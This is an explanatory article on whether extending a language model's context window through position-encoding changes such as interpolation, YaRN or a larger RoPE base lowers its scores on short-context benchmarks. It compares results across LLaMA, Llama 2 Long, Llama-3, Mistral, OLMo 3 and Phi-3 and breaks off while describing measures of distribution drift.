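# Does extending a language model's context window degrade its short-context performance?

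## How a context window is set and how it is extended

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can use at once. Text outside the window, such as the start of a very long conversation, has no influence on the next prediction. Developers set the window when they train the model. *DataSculpt* (2024), a paper on preparing long training data, describes how they join documents end to end to fill a sequence as long as the window, then train the model to predict each token from the ones before it.

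Meta's first LLaMA models, from 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens. Windows of 128K are now common. (K usually means 1,024 in this literature, so 128K is 131,072 tokens, which some papers write as 131K.) Developers create many of these long windows by extension. They train a model on short sequences, then change how the model encodes position and train it further on long sequences. The model's window before the change is its native window. Short-context performance means the model's scores on tasks that fit well inside its native window. Extension can lower these scores, raise them or leave them unchanged.

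### Attention and position

Most language models of this kind are Transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, uses the softmax function to convert these scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values multiplied by their weights. A layer does this in several parallel "heads", each with its own queries and keys.

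Nothing in that calculation refers to word order. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows that if someone shuffles the input to basic self-attention, the same outputs come back, shuffled in the same way. The model therefore needs a separate signal for position. Llama and many other models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of components and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer multiplies a query by a key, the absolute positions cancel and only the distance between the two tokens remains. At a relative distance of m tokens, component pair i has turned through an angle, in radians, of

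m · b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the head dimension, the number of components in each query or key vector, and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. The constant b is the RoPE base, originally 10,000, which sets how quickly the rotations slow from one pair to the next.

LLaMA 7B has a head dimension of 128, which makes 64 pairs of dimensions. Pair 0 turns one radian per token, so it completes a circle in just over six tokens, while pair 63 takes about 54,400. Li compares the pairs to clock hands, with the fast ones distinguishing neighbouring tokens and the slow ones registering longer distances.

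Problems with longer texts start in the slowest-rotating pairs. In Llama 2, which has a native window of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle during training, so a longer text moves them to angles the model was not trained on. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured the effect using perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts text (a model guessing evenly among 20 tokens would score 20). On a collection of books, LLaMA 7B scored 7.20 at its native 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model. The failure extended to nearby text, as the model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900.

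Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the attention score varies with distance. The score is a sum of waves, one for each component pair, and training constrains that sum only at distances inside the window. When they fitted such a curve to random points, its value stayed between roughly −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048 tokens, but exceeded 8,000 at longer distances. Because the softmax weights must sum to one, a single score that large would take almost all the attention away from relevant text nearby. The curve is an illustration and was not measured in a trained model, but *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) also reports that attention distributions tend to collapse once inputs exceed the window.

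Training a model on longer sequences without changing its position encoding extends the context window slowly. When Chen and colleagues tried this with LLaMA, the effective window grew from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560 after more than 10,000 training batches.

### Position scaling

Position scaling changes the rotations so that distant tokens fall within the range of angles the model saw in training. Chen and colleagues proposed the simplest version, position interpolation, which multiplies every position by the ratio of the old window to the new one. Extending a window from 8K to 32K, for example, divides positions by 4. Token 32,000 then receives the angles of position 8,000, and neighbouring tokens sit 0.25 apart instead of 1. The rotation formula works at fractional positions, so the architecture doesn't change. The theoretical upper bound on how far attention scores can deviate is about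 600 times smaller with interpolation than for positions beyond the window. With no further training, an interpolated LLaMA 7B kept its perplexity below 20 at 8,192 tokens. After 200 training steps, its perplexity was lower than the original model's at 2,048 tokens, and 1,000 steps were enough to extend models to 32,768.

Interpolation slows every pair by the same factor, including the fast pairs that separate adjacent words, which is one way position scaling can harm short inputs. Raising the RoPE base avoids some of this harm. Pair 0 keeps its speed, because b^0 is 1 for any b, and each later pair slows more than the one before. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, raised the base of Llama 2 from 10,000 to 500,000, which stretches the slowest pair's full circle from about 54,400 tokens to roughly 2.6 million. They had found that with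 the original encoding the model could not attend beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long text, which they attributed to RoPE weakening attention to distant tokens too steeply. When they compared four encodings, each trained on 80 billion tokens, only ordinary RoPE with the larger base could still retrieve the first sentence of an input at the full 32,768 tokens.

"NTK-aware" scaling, a rule that began among open-source developers, multiplies the base by s^(d/(d−2)), where s is the factor by which the window grows and d is the head dimension. This slows the slowest pair by exactly s. For a fourfold extension with a head dimension of 128, a base of 10,000 becomes about 40,900. Developers often choose a much larger base than the rule gives. For the eightfold extension by Xiong and colleagues, it would have given about 83,000, a sixth of what they used. The *ZAYA1-8B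 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base of 1 million at 32K and 5 million at 131K. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, object that the best base for a given extension usually has to be found by trial and error, so getting a good result takes more work.

Their own method, YaRN, treats each pair according to how many full circles it completes within the native window. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues leave a pair unchanged if it completes more than 32, since such pairs carry the order of nearby tokens. If a pair completes less than one, they slow its rotation by the full factor s, as position interpolation would. Pairs in between get a blend of the two. In Llama 2, 21 pairs are unchanged, 18 are fully interpolated and 25 are blended. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant slightly above one, (0.1 ln s + 1)², which sharpens the softmax. For a fourfold extension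 the constant is about 1.30. Peng and colleagues fitted this formula to the values that gave LLaMA models the lowest perplexity, rather than deriving it.

Newer recipes combine and refine these techniques. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes extending AMD's model from 4K to 64K with YaRN and a base of 8 million. In JetBrains' programming model, Mellum 2, some layers attend to the whole input and others only to a fixed span of recent tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying YaRN only to the whole-input layers, because the others never encounter unfamiliar distances. At 64K, this method scored 0.64 on RULER, a long-context test described below, compared with 0.52 for a larger base in every layer and 0.33 for no change. A prompt-formatting problem lowered all three scores, so the ranking is more reliable than the values.

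### The training sequence

Position scaling alone rarely produces a model that uses its new window well. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* that models extended with minimal training fail even to find one planted sentence in a long text, and that learning to do so reliably takes billions of tokens of long documents. Developers therefore usually pretrain a model on short sequences, scale its positions, continue pretraining on longer sequences (continual long-context training), and then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example instructions and answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, place the long-context stage in "mid-training", a phase between general pretraining and post-training in which developers add particular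 skills while keeping some general data in the mix to protect existing ones.

The main reason not to train at full length from the start is the computation required. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so a sequence eight times as long involves about 64 times as many comparisons, or eight times as many per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives this quadratic growth as Meta's reason for leaving long sequences until late in pretraining. Xiong and colleagues compared the two approaches by training 7-billion-parameter models on equal numbers of tokens. Starting with sequences of 4,096 tokens and switching to 32,768 after 80% of training took 40% less computation than using 32,768 throughout. The model that switched predicted text slightly better. On four long-document tests, it tied on one, scored slightly higher on another and scored lower on two, most clearly on questions about scientific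 papers (25.0 against 28.6). Xiong and colleagues read this as almost no loss, which seems fair for the four tests as a whole.

Long documents are also scarce. In the open collections that Gao and colleagues examined, texts of at least 64K tokens totaled about 99 billion tokens in code repositories and 33 billion in books, with much less from other sources. By comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on over 30 trillion tokens at a sequence length of 4,096 before their long-context stage, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A developer can pack short documents together to fill a long sequence, but the result contains few long-range connections to learn from.

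The amount of long training varies enormously between models:

| Model | Sequence lengths in training | Tokens at the longer lengths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Long 7B and 13B | 4K, then 32K | 400 billion | Xiong and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B | 8K, then up to 128K in six stages | about 800 billion | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| ProLong-8B | 8K, then 64K, then 512K | 20 billion at each length | Gao and colleagues |
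| Qwen3 | 4K, then 32K | hundreds of billions | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| ZAYA1-8B | 4K, then 32K, then 131K | 1.2 trillion, then 660 billion (SFT) | *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* |
| Mellum 2 | 8K, then 128K | about 117 billion | *Mellum2 Technical Report* |

Developers disagree about when to stop long-context training. Mellum 2's RULER scores came within about one percentage point of their final values after 30 billion tokens, and its developers continued mainly to let another part of the network settle. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear plateau in a 1.22-billion-parameter model over roughly 100 billion tokens at 32K, and the gains survived a later extension to 128K and supervised fine-tuning. The two models differ in size, data and training length, so one model's result may not hold for the other.

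Some recipes check or try to restore short-context performance during extension. Meta lengthened Llama 3's window in steps, each taken only after the model's scores on short tasks had "recovered completely" and it could find a planted sentence anywhere in inputs of the current length. The word "recovered" suggests that Meta expected scores to dip at each step. Instella-MoE has a second long-context training stage with a rebalanced data mix, meant to restore mathematics, code and reasoning skills that can regress in the first.

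Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may use short or long examples. Gao and colleagues got good long-context results using only short instructions, and long-context examples made up only 0.11% of Llama 3's SFT set. Mellum 2's developers packed their SFT data into sequences of 131,072 tokens.

Training-free extension leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters only how the model runs at inference, for example by rescaling positions or changing which tokens attend to which. Peng and colleagues report that a version of YaRN that adjusts its scale factor to the length of the current input can more than double a context window without further training. This approach needs no long training data and no training run, so it can't overwrite what the model has already learned. But a fixed scale factor alters the rotations in short inputs as well as long ones, so the model's answers to short inputs can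 still change.

### The benchmarks

MMLU and GSM8K are two common tests of short-context performance. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), tests knowledge with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Non-specialists hired online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate expert performance at 89.8%. GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

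HumanEval, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), tests programming with 164 hand-written problems. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, check whether the model's code works. With so few problems, solving one more or one fewer changes the score by 0.6 points. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, report 15.24 for position interpolation and 17.07 for a larger base, a difference of three problems.

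The best-known test of long-context performance, needle-in-a-haystack, hides one fact in a long text and checks whether the model can retrieve it. Most long-window models now do this almost perfectly. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is harder, with 13 synthetic tasks at lengths from 4K to 128K. Some hide several facts among decoys. Others require the model to follow a chain of variable assignments, pick out the most frequent words in a list, or answer a question whose source paragraph lies among irrelevant ones. The artificial text limits how much a model can rely on parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights. The pass mark is Llama 2 7B's score at 4K, and a model's effective length is the longest input at which it still passes. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with advertised windows of 32K or more, and only half passed at 32K.

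*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark closer to ordinary use, with inputs of up to 128K tokens and seven categories of task: answering questions from retrieved passages, writing answers with citations, ranking passages by relevance, learning a classification task from many examples, answering questions about whole books, summarizing, and synthetic recall. For summaries and some of the book questions, another language model grades the output against a reference answer, because the older method of counting shared words barely separated strong models from weak ones. Yen and colleagues tested 59 models and found that scores on simple needle tests did not reliably predict scores on the more realistic tasks.

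The comparison also depends on the training stage at which the model is tested. Gao and colleagues measure short tasks before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to compare the extended model directly with its base model, and long tasks after SFT, because some long-context gains appear only then. Their short-context average covers MMLU, GSM8K and three commonsense and reasoning tests (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge).

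## Measured losses and gains on short tasks after extension

Models with extended context windows have lost as much as ten points in their average score on short tasks and gained as much as six points in a single skill. The largest losses come from training runs of about a billion tokens on long text alone, while the clearest gains come from a 400-billion-token run that also added new data.

### The first results

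In 2023, Chen and colleagues used position interpolation to extend the context windows of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. At their batch sizes, 1,000 training steps amount to roughly half a billion tokens for an 8,192-token window and 4 billion for the longest window, 32,768 tokens. They report a "minor degradation" on several standard benchmarks with inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Perplexity at that length changed little, rising by 0.01 to 0.05 on a collection of mathematical texts. On books, the 7B model's perplexity fell from 7.20 to 7.13 with an 8,192-token window and rose to 7.23 with a 32,768-token window. Chen and colleagues expected a small loss because interpolation also places the positions of short inputs closer together.

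Llama 2 Long, released later that year, instead improved on short tasks. Xiong and colleagues extended the 7B and 13B models to 32,768 tokens and the 34B and 70B models to 16,384, training each on 400 billion more tokens. Each model scored higher than its original in coding, mathematics, MMLU, commonsense and open question answering. The 70B model's MMLU score rose from 68.9 to 71.7 and its mathematics average from 35.2 to 41.3. GSM8K, part of that average, rose from 56.8 to 65.4. The smallest of the 20 gains was also at 70B, in open question answering (63.6 to 64.0).

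Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains on short tasks to the extra computation and the knowledge in the newly added data. If they are right, the longer sequences themselves may not have helped.

### A billion tokens of long text

Most developers outside the largest companies can't afford to train on 400 billion tokens, so the effect of brief extension training matters more to them. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 17 short benchmarks in *LongReD*. They trained Llama-3-8B (native window 8K) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (32K) on about 1 billion tokens of only long sequences. These runs were baselines for their proposed remedy, which uses the original model as a teacher.

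| Skill (number of tests) | Llama-3-8B, original | 32K, larger base | 32K, interpolation | 128K, larger base | Mistral-7B-v0.3, original | 128K, larger base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (3) | 68.18 | 65.39 | 63.84 | 64.06 | 65.36 | 55.29 |
| Coding (2) | 41.20 | 29.32 | 27.13 | 30.04 | 33.20 | 26.37 |
| Mathematics (2) | 30.12 | 29.50 | 26.18 | 27.72 | 26.98 | 15.79 |
| Reading comprehension (5) | 63.78 | 60.98 | 61.95 | 60.49 | 68.07 | 52.93 |
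| Commonsense (5) | 72.54 | 69.83 | 67.71 | 68.37 | 61.86 | 53.07 |
| Average of the five skills | 55.16 | 51.00 | 49.36 | 50.14 | 51.09 | 40.68 |

With a larger RoPE base and a 32K window, Llama-3-8B scored lower on 16 of the 17 tests. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, where the model's score rose by half a point. Most losses were between one and six points. MMLU, for example, fell from 64.8 to 62.0. GSM8K fell less, from 50.0 to 49.2.

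Coding scores fell much further, but almost entirely because of one test. HumanEval dropped from 34.75 (57 problems solved) before extension to 14.02 (23 problems) after. MBPP, a second set of short programming problems, dropped only from 48.28 to 44.62. Since the overall average weights each skill equally and coding has just two tests, HumanEval accounts for about half of the 4.2-point fall in the average. Dong and colleagues gave the model three worked examples before each MBPP problem and none before HumanEval. Without an example to copy, the extended model may lay out or end its answers differently, which could explain part of the HumanEval loss, though they did not test this.

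Quadrupling the new window from 32K to 128K lowered Llama-3-8B's average score by less than another point (51.00 to 50.14). Mistral lost over ten points at 128K, even though its window only grew fourfold. Its GSM8K score fell from 45.56 to 26.38 and its MMLU score from 62.3 to 51.9. It also did badly on long inputs, scoring 44.63 on RULER against 69.70 for Llama-3-8B at the same window. Since Mistral was weak at both lengths, the recipe probably suited it poorly, rather than trading short-context ability for long-context ability. Its commonsense results also need some caution, because the paper lists the same five scores for this run and for a second run on different data, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

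Dong and colleagues limit their conclusion to light training of this kind. They note that some short-task abilities may stay largely intact or improve in runs of more than 100 billion tokens, and cite Llama 2 Long and Llama 3 as examples.

### Released models with two windows

Some developers publish a model both before and after extension, so outsiders can compare the two. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) compared such versions from two families in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They tested the 4K and 128K versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 at 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, and the 8K and 65K versions of OLMo 3, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI, at 7 and 32 billion. They ran MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and a suite of multiple-choice tests covering science, medicine and common sense. Each model answered once with worked examples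 in the prompt and once without.

The long-window version was significantly worse in 20 of these 24 comparisons. Three others, all with worked examples, showed no significant loss: BBH for the smaller Phi-3, MMLU for the smaller OLMo 3, and the multiple-choice suite for the larger OLMo 3. In the last comparison, MMLU without worked examples, the 32B OLMo 3 did better with the long window. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested only for losses, so they did not test whether this gain was significant.

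The direction is consistent, but with thousands of benchmark questions, even a small loss can be statistically significant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the same two stages. After 50 billion tokens of extension training, the 7B model fell from 59.8 to 54.4 on the mathematics average and from 31.9 to 30.6 in coding, while MMLU stayed at 66.9. After 100 billion tokens, the 32B model fell from 69.7 to 61.4 in mathematics and from 76.9 to 76.2 on MMLU, while coding stayed at 39.7. Both models improved slightly at answering open questions. The mathematics losses occurred even though these runs were far longer than those of Dong and colleagues and about two-thirds of their text came from the previous, short-sequence stage.

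Extending a model that already has a long window can also lower its scores on short tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length*, extended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 128K to 1 million tokens in three stages, using 1.2 billion tokens of long documents, synthetic long tasks and ordinary instructions. The model's score on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 77.4 to 65.9. Its scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) fell by 1.4 and 2.2 points. Two scores rose, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) from 26.8 to 30.4 and MUSR (reasoning over short narratives) from 36.9 to 41.5.

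Wang and colleagues' 3B model shows a larger IFEval loss, from 73.9 to 57.0, but this may not be a true before-and-after comparison. The 73.9 belongs to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while the training details list the starting model as Llama-3.2-3B, the name of the version without instruction training. If that listing is exact, the gap partly reflects the difference between Meta's instruction training and their own. Their suggestion that a better post-training mix could reduce the IFEval loss fits this reading.

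Wang and colleagues also tracked RULER at lengths the original 8B model could already handle. Those scores rose in the first stage, at 256K, then declined at 512K and 1 million. The final model scored slightly below the original at 32K (89.5 against 89.8) and 64K (84.0 against 85.4), but above it at 128K (82.0 against 78.5).

### Which skills fall most

MMLU is the nearest thing to a common yardstick across these models, and it often moves less than other scores from the same model:

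| Model | Old and new window | Extra tokens | MMLU | Another score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4K to 32K | 400 billion | 45.3 to 47.8 | Coding, 16.8 to 20.6 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 4K to 16K | 400 billion | 68.9 to 71.7 | Mathematics, 35.2 to 41.3 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 8K to 32K | 1 billion | 64.8 to 62.0 | Coding, 41.2 to 29.3 | Dong and colleagues |
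| Llama-3-8B | 8K to 128K | 1 billion | 64.8 to 61.4 | Coding, 41.2 to 30.0 | Dong and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32K to 128K | 1 billion | 62.3 to 51.9 | Mathematics, 27.0 to 15.8 | Dong and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8K to 65K | 50 billion | 66.9 to 66.9 | Mathematics, 59.8 to 54.4 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 32B | 8K to 65K | 100 billion | 76.9 to 76.2 | Mathematics, 69.7 to 61.4 | Ettinger and colleagues |
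| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128K to 1M | 1.2 billion | 37.5 to 35.3 (MMLU-Pro) | Instruction following, 77.4 to 65.9 | Wang and colleagues |

The skill that suffers most varies by model. Llama-3-8B lost heavily in coding and hardly at all in mathematics at 32K, while OLMo 3 did the reverse. The big losses tend to fall on tasks where the model has to write out a calculation, a program or a response in a set form. One wrong step or misplaced symbol can spoil such an answer, whereas on a multiple-choice question the model only has to keep rating the right option above the others. This is an inference from a handful of models, and Mistral's ten-point fall on MMLU shows that knowledge questions can suffer too.

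### Why the results are hard to compare

Whether extension appears to harm short-task performance can depend on the benchmarks chosen. For the 7B OLMo 3, MMLU alone would suggest no loss. An average can also hide a loss. The mean of the five short-task scores that Wang and colleagues give for their 8B model falls by only 1.4 points, because gains on GPQA and MUSR offset most of the 11.5-point loss in instruction following. The GPQA gain may mean little, since both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

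The studies also scored MMLU differently. Dong and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, while Uzunoglu and colleagues had the model write an answer and extracted the letter from it. The second method can also lower a model's score when its answer is correct but badly presented. The same problem may explain an extreme result from another of Dong and colleagues' runs, in which they mixed short text into the training data. That model's score fell from 72.06 to 0.89 on the reading test SQuAD v2, and from 53.18 to 0.17 on DROP, which requires some arithmetic on a passage. Yet it scored 72.60 on TriviaQA and 82.60 on BoolQ, close to the original model's scores. A change in output format is a more plausible cause than a loss of reading ability, because the model still did well on two tests and the two it failed both compare the words of the output with a reference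 answer.

Researchers also test models at different stages of training. The Llama 2 Long, OLMo 3 and LongReD scores above come from base models, before supervised fine-tuning. The Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 comparisons use instruction-tuned models whose long and short versions were tuned differently, so a loss could come from the longer window or from the tuning. Further training may also change the result in either direction. The base version of Llama 2 Long 70B beat its original on every short-task average, but after instruction tuning the long chat model scored 60.95 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against 64.14 for Llama 2 Chat. The test has only 817 questions, so a gap of this size could be chance.

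Noise of that kind varies greatly between benchmarks. Treating the questions as a random sample gives a standard error of about 3.7 points for a HumanEval score near 35% and about 0.3 points for an MMLU score near 77%. Llama-3-8B's 20-point drop on HumanEval is well outside the noise, but the 32B OLMo 3's 0.7-point drop on MMLU is not clearly outside it. Ettinger and colleagues had to deal with noise when choosing between small trial models, which scored no better than guessing on some tasks. They averaged related tasks together, added questions to noisy tests and dropped some tests altogether. Neither the standard errors nor these steps account for variation between training runs. They ran the 32B model's extension only once, so nobody knows how much a second run of the same recipe would have differed.

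### The missing control

Comparing a model before and after extension doesn't isolate the effect of the longer window. Extension changes the sequence length and usually the position encoding, but it also gives the model more training, often on different data. Separating these effects would require a control model, trained from the same starting point on the same extra tokens with the old window. Comparing the control with the original model would show the effect of further training, and comparing it with the extended model would show the effect of extension. Developers rarely train such a control because it costs nearly as much as the extension and produces a model they have no use for.

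Xiong and colleagues did not train one for Llama 2 Long. They did vary the data, which gives a partial answer. Using 7B models extended to 32K, they compared their new data mix with Llama 2's original mix, and then changed the share of long documents in the original:

| Data for the extension | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| New mix | 48.62 | 17.08 |
| Llama 2's mix | 46.30 | 15.24 |
| Llama 2's mix, most long text removed | 46.25 | 17.07 |
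| Llama 2's mix, more long text | 46.25 | 17.07 |

The new data adds about 2.3 points on MMLU, regardless of the share of long documents. Training on the old data still gives a score about one point above the original Llama 2 7B's 45.3. The additional training, the longer sequences or small differences in testing could explain that gain. The new-mix model's 48.62 is 0.8 above the score Xiong and colleagues report for the finished 7B model. The HumanEval differences amount to three problems, too few to support a conclusion.

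The Llama 2 Long results show that a model can improve on short tasks during context extension, but not that extension caused the improvement. Llama 2 might have gained as much or more from training on the same 400 billion tokens at a context length of 4,096. If it would have gained more, training on long sequences reduced short-task performance relative to training on short ones, and the published comparison doesn't measure that loss.

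The same gap weakens the evidence for losses. Dong and colleagues trained on SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books and code, and did not report a run on the same billion tokens at Llama-3-8B's native 8K alone. Some of the fall may come from training a finished model on data worse than its original data, which could hurt it at any length. OLMo 3's mathematics loss may also come from a change in data. The stage before extension used a mix chosen to strengthen mathematics and code, and the extension stage replaced a third of that mix with scientific documents, some of them with synthetic exercises added. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that data quality alone can't explain why the long versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3 do worse, since these had seen more data than the short ones. But more data only helps if it teaches what the benchmark tests, and a control at 8K would show how much of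 the loss occurs without a longer window. For small models pretrained from scratch, Uzunoglu and colleagues did hold the data and the number of tokens fixed while varying the window.

### Short scores as a guide to long ones

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) found in *Cracks in the Foundation* that short-task scores are a poor guide to long-context performance. They pretrained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended each with the same 10 billion tokens at 64K. The models differed only in design choices also found in recent Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. After extension, their HELMET scores at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

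Measurements taken beforehand poorly predicted where a model would fall in that range. For each one, Bertsch and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in HELMET scores that a straight-line fit accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average of 16 short benchmarks before extension had an R² of 0.17. Training loss had an R² of 0.29 at the end of pretraining and 0.06 at the end of extension. Even HELMET's own tasks at 8K, run before extension, had an R² of only 0.32.

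A count of design choices did much better, with an R² of 0.67. Bertsch and colleagues counted how many of four features a model had: normalising queries and keys, sharing keys and values between attention heads, limiting some layers to a sliding window of recent tokens, and pretraining at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. Most of these lowered scores a little alone and much more in combination. A sliding window lowered the HELMET score by 1.1 points in a model whose heads did not share keys and values, but by nine points on average in models whose heads did. More long-context training didn't close the gaps. After 50 billion tokens of extension, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion.

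The weak correlation is partly due to the experiment's design. All 26 models were trained on the same data and had nearly the same short-task scores, which left little variation to predict from. Short-task scores would probably be more predictive across models of very different quality. The models were also lightly trained by current standards. But a developer choosing between designs on a fixed budget is in much the same position as Bertsch and colleagues, comparing models that score about the same on every short test.

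Models with similar long-context scores can differ on short tasks, so long-context scores are not a safe substitute for short-task scores. Dong and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B to 32K tokens in two ways, training only on long text both times. The version with a larger RoPE base scored 82.80 on RULER, and the version with position interpolation scored 82.17. On short tasks, the interpolated version scored 1.6 points lower than the other on average and 3.3 points lower in mathematics.

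## How changing the position encoding disturbs short inputs

Researchers can test the effect of the position encoding on its own, without training a control model. They change the rotations, keep the weights fixed, and rerun the short benchmarks. A drop in scores can't come from forgetting or poor training data, because the model gets no further training.

### The angles inside the native window

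Llama-3-8B has a head dimension of 128 and a RoPE base of 500,000. Gao and colleagues raised the base to 8 million when they extended the model to 64K. For two tokens 1,000 positions apart, well inside the native window of 8K, the rotation formula gives these angles:

| Pair | Angle at base 500,000 (radians) | Angle at base 8 million (radians) | Distance that used to give the new angle |
|---|---|---|---|
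| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 tokens |
| 16 | 37.6 | 18.8 | 500 tokens |
| 32 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 250 tokens |
| 48 | 0.053 | 0.0066 | 125 tokens |

Pair 0 is unchanged, while pair 32 turns 0.35 radians instead of 1.41. The smaller angle changes the attention score, because a pair's contribution depends on the cosine of the angle between its query and key components. If the two components pointed the same way before rotation, pair 32 now contributes 94% of its maximum at this distance, up from 16%. The softmax weights calculated from the score also change, even though the tokens and model weights are the same.

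At a distance of 1,000 tokens, pair 16 now has the angle it used to have at 500, and pair 32 has the angle it used to have at 250. Each of these angles occurred in training, but never in this combination. Position interpolation keeps the pairs consistent with one another, but for the same eightfold extension it would put neighbouring tokens an eighth of a position apart, a spacing that also did not occur in training.

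Closer tokens are affected too, through faster pairs. At a distance of 10 tokens, pair 8 turns 1.37 radians instead of 1.94.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*, explain that the fast pairs in an attention head separate neighbouring tokens but can also disrupt the head's preferences between tokens, which the slow pairs keep steady. Adjacent positions look alike if the fast pairs have too little weight, while too much weight can reverse a preference as distance changes, so that a query for "country" scores "chair" above "France".

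Wu and colleagues study long inputs, but the same pairs also produce the scores on short ones. A larger base turns some moderately fast pairs into slow ones, which upsets a balance the model learned in training. Their experiments suggest that a finished model is sensitive to this balance. They adjusted only the fast components, without training, and raised accuracy on long-context tasks by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those are the best results from many task settings, so typical effects are smaller.

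### Benchmark scores with the weights unchanged

Gao and colleagues ran the direct test on Llama-3-8B. They raised its RoPE base, changed no weights, and measured five short tasks:

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1 | 66.5 | 59.4 | 77.1 | 44.7 | 66.0 |
| Larger base, no training | 81.5 | 64.7 | 58.1 | 75.5 | 40.1 | 64.0 |
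| Trained on a long-text SlimPajama mix | 81.0 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 75.1 | 40.6 | 63.5 |

All five scores fell. The GSM8K score fell by 4.6 points, more than twice as much as any other, which fits the earlier pattern of larger losses on tests where the model has to write out its working.

The average fell by 2.0 points from the base change alone and by 2.4 points after training on long text. Training lets the weights adapt to the new rotations, which repairs some damage, but it can also cause forgetting, which adds some. Because the 2.4-point drop is the net result of these effects, the encoding's share of it can't be calculated by dividing 2.0 by 2.4.

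A second experiment suggests that the repair can be nearly complete. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B three times on 5 billion tokens of the same mixed long and short text, varying only the base:

| RoPE base in training | Short-context average | Long-context average |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (original) | 65.0 | 29.1 |
| 4 million | 65.3 | 48.7 |
| 8 million | 65.5 | 54.6 |

After this training, the models with larger bases no longer did worse on short tasks. The run that kept the original base scored lowest on them, though a half-point difference between single runs is too small to show that a larger base helps with short tasks. That run did far worse than the others on long tasks. The disturbance to short inputs therefore appears to be mostly temporary when the change of base is moderate and the model is trained on a few billion tokens of good data.

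### Measuring the change inside the model

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a change in the first layer's attention alters the queries, keys and values in every later layer. Dong and colleagues call the overall result "distribution drift" and measure it in two ways, both of which compare the original and extended models on the same text.

The first is the similarity of hidden states, the vectors that a layer outputs for each token. For a text of T tokens, with h_t the original model's hidden state at position t and h′_t the extended model's,

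similarity = (1/T) · Σ_t cos(h_t, h′_t)

A value of 1 means that the two models' vectors point the same way at every position. The measure ignores differences in length.

The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the distributions are attention weights. If a_tj is the weight that token t gives to token j in one head of the original model, and a′_tj is the weight in the extended model,

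KL divergence = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_(j≤t) a_tj · log(a_tj / a′_tj)

The result is zero when the weights match exactly. It rises most when the extended model gives little weight to a token that the original model weighted heavily.

Dong and colleagues calculated both on 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens each, which fit the native window of Llama-3-8B. They tested two models of their own and one that Gradient AI had extended from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The "before" columns give results for the new base with the original weights.

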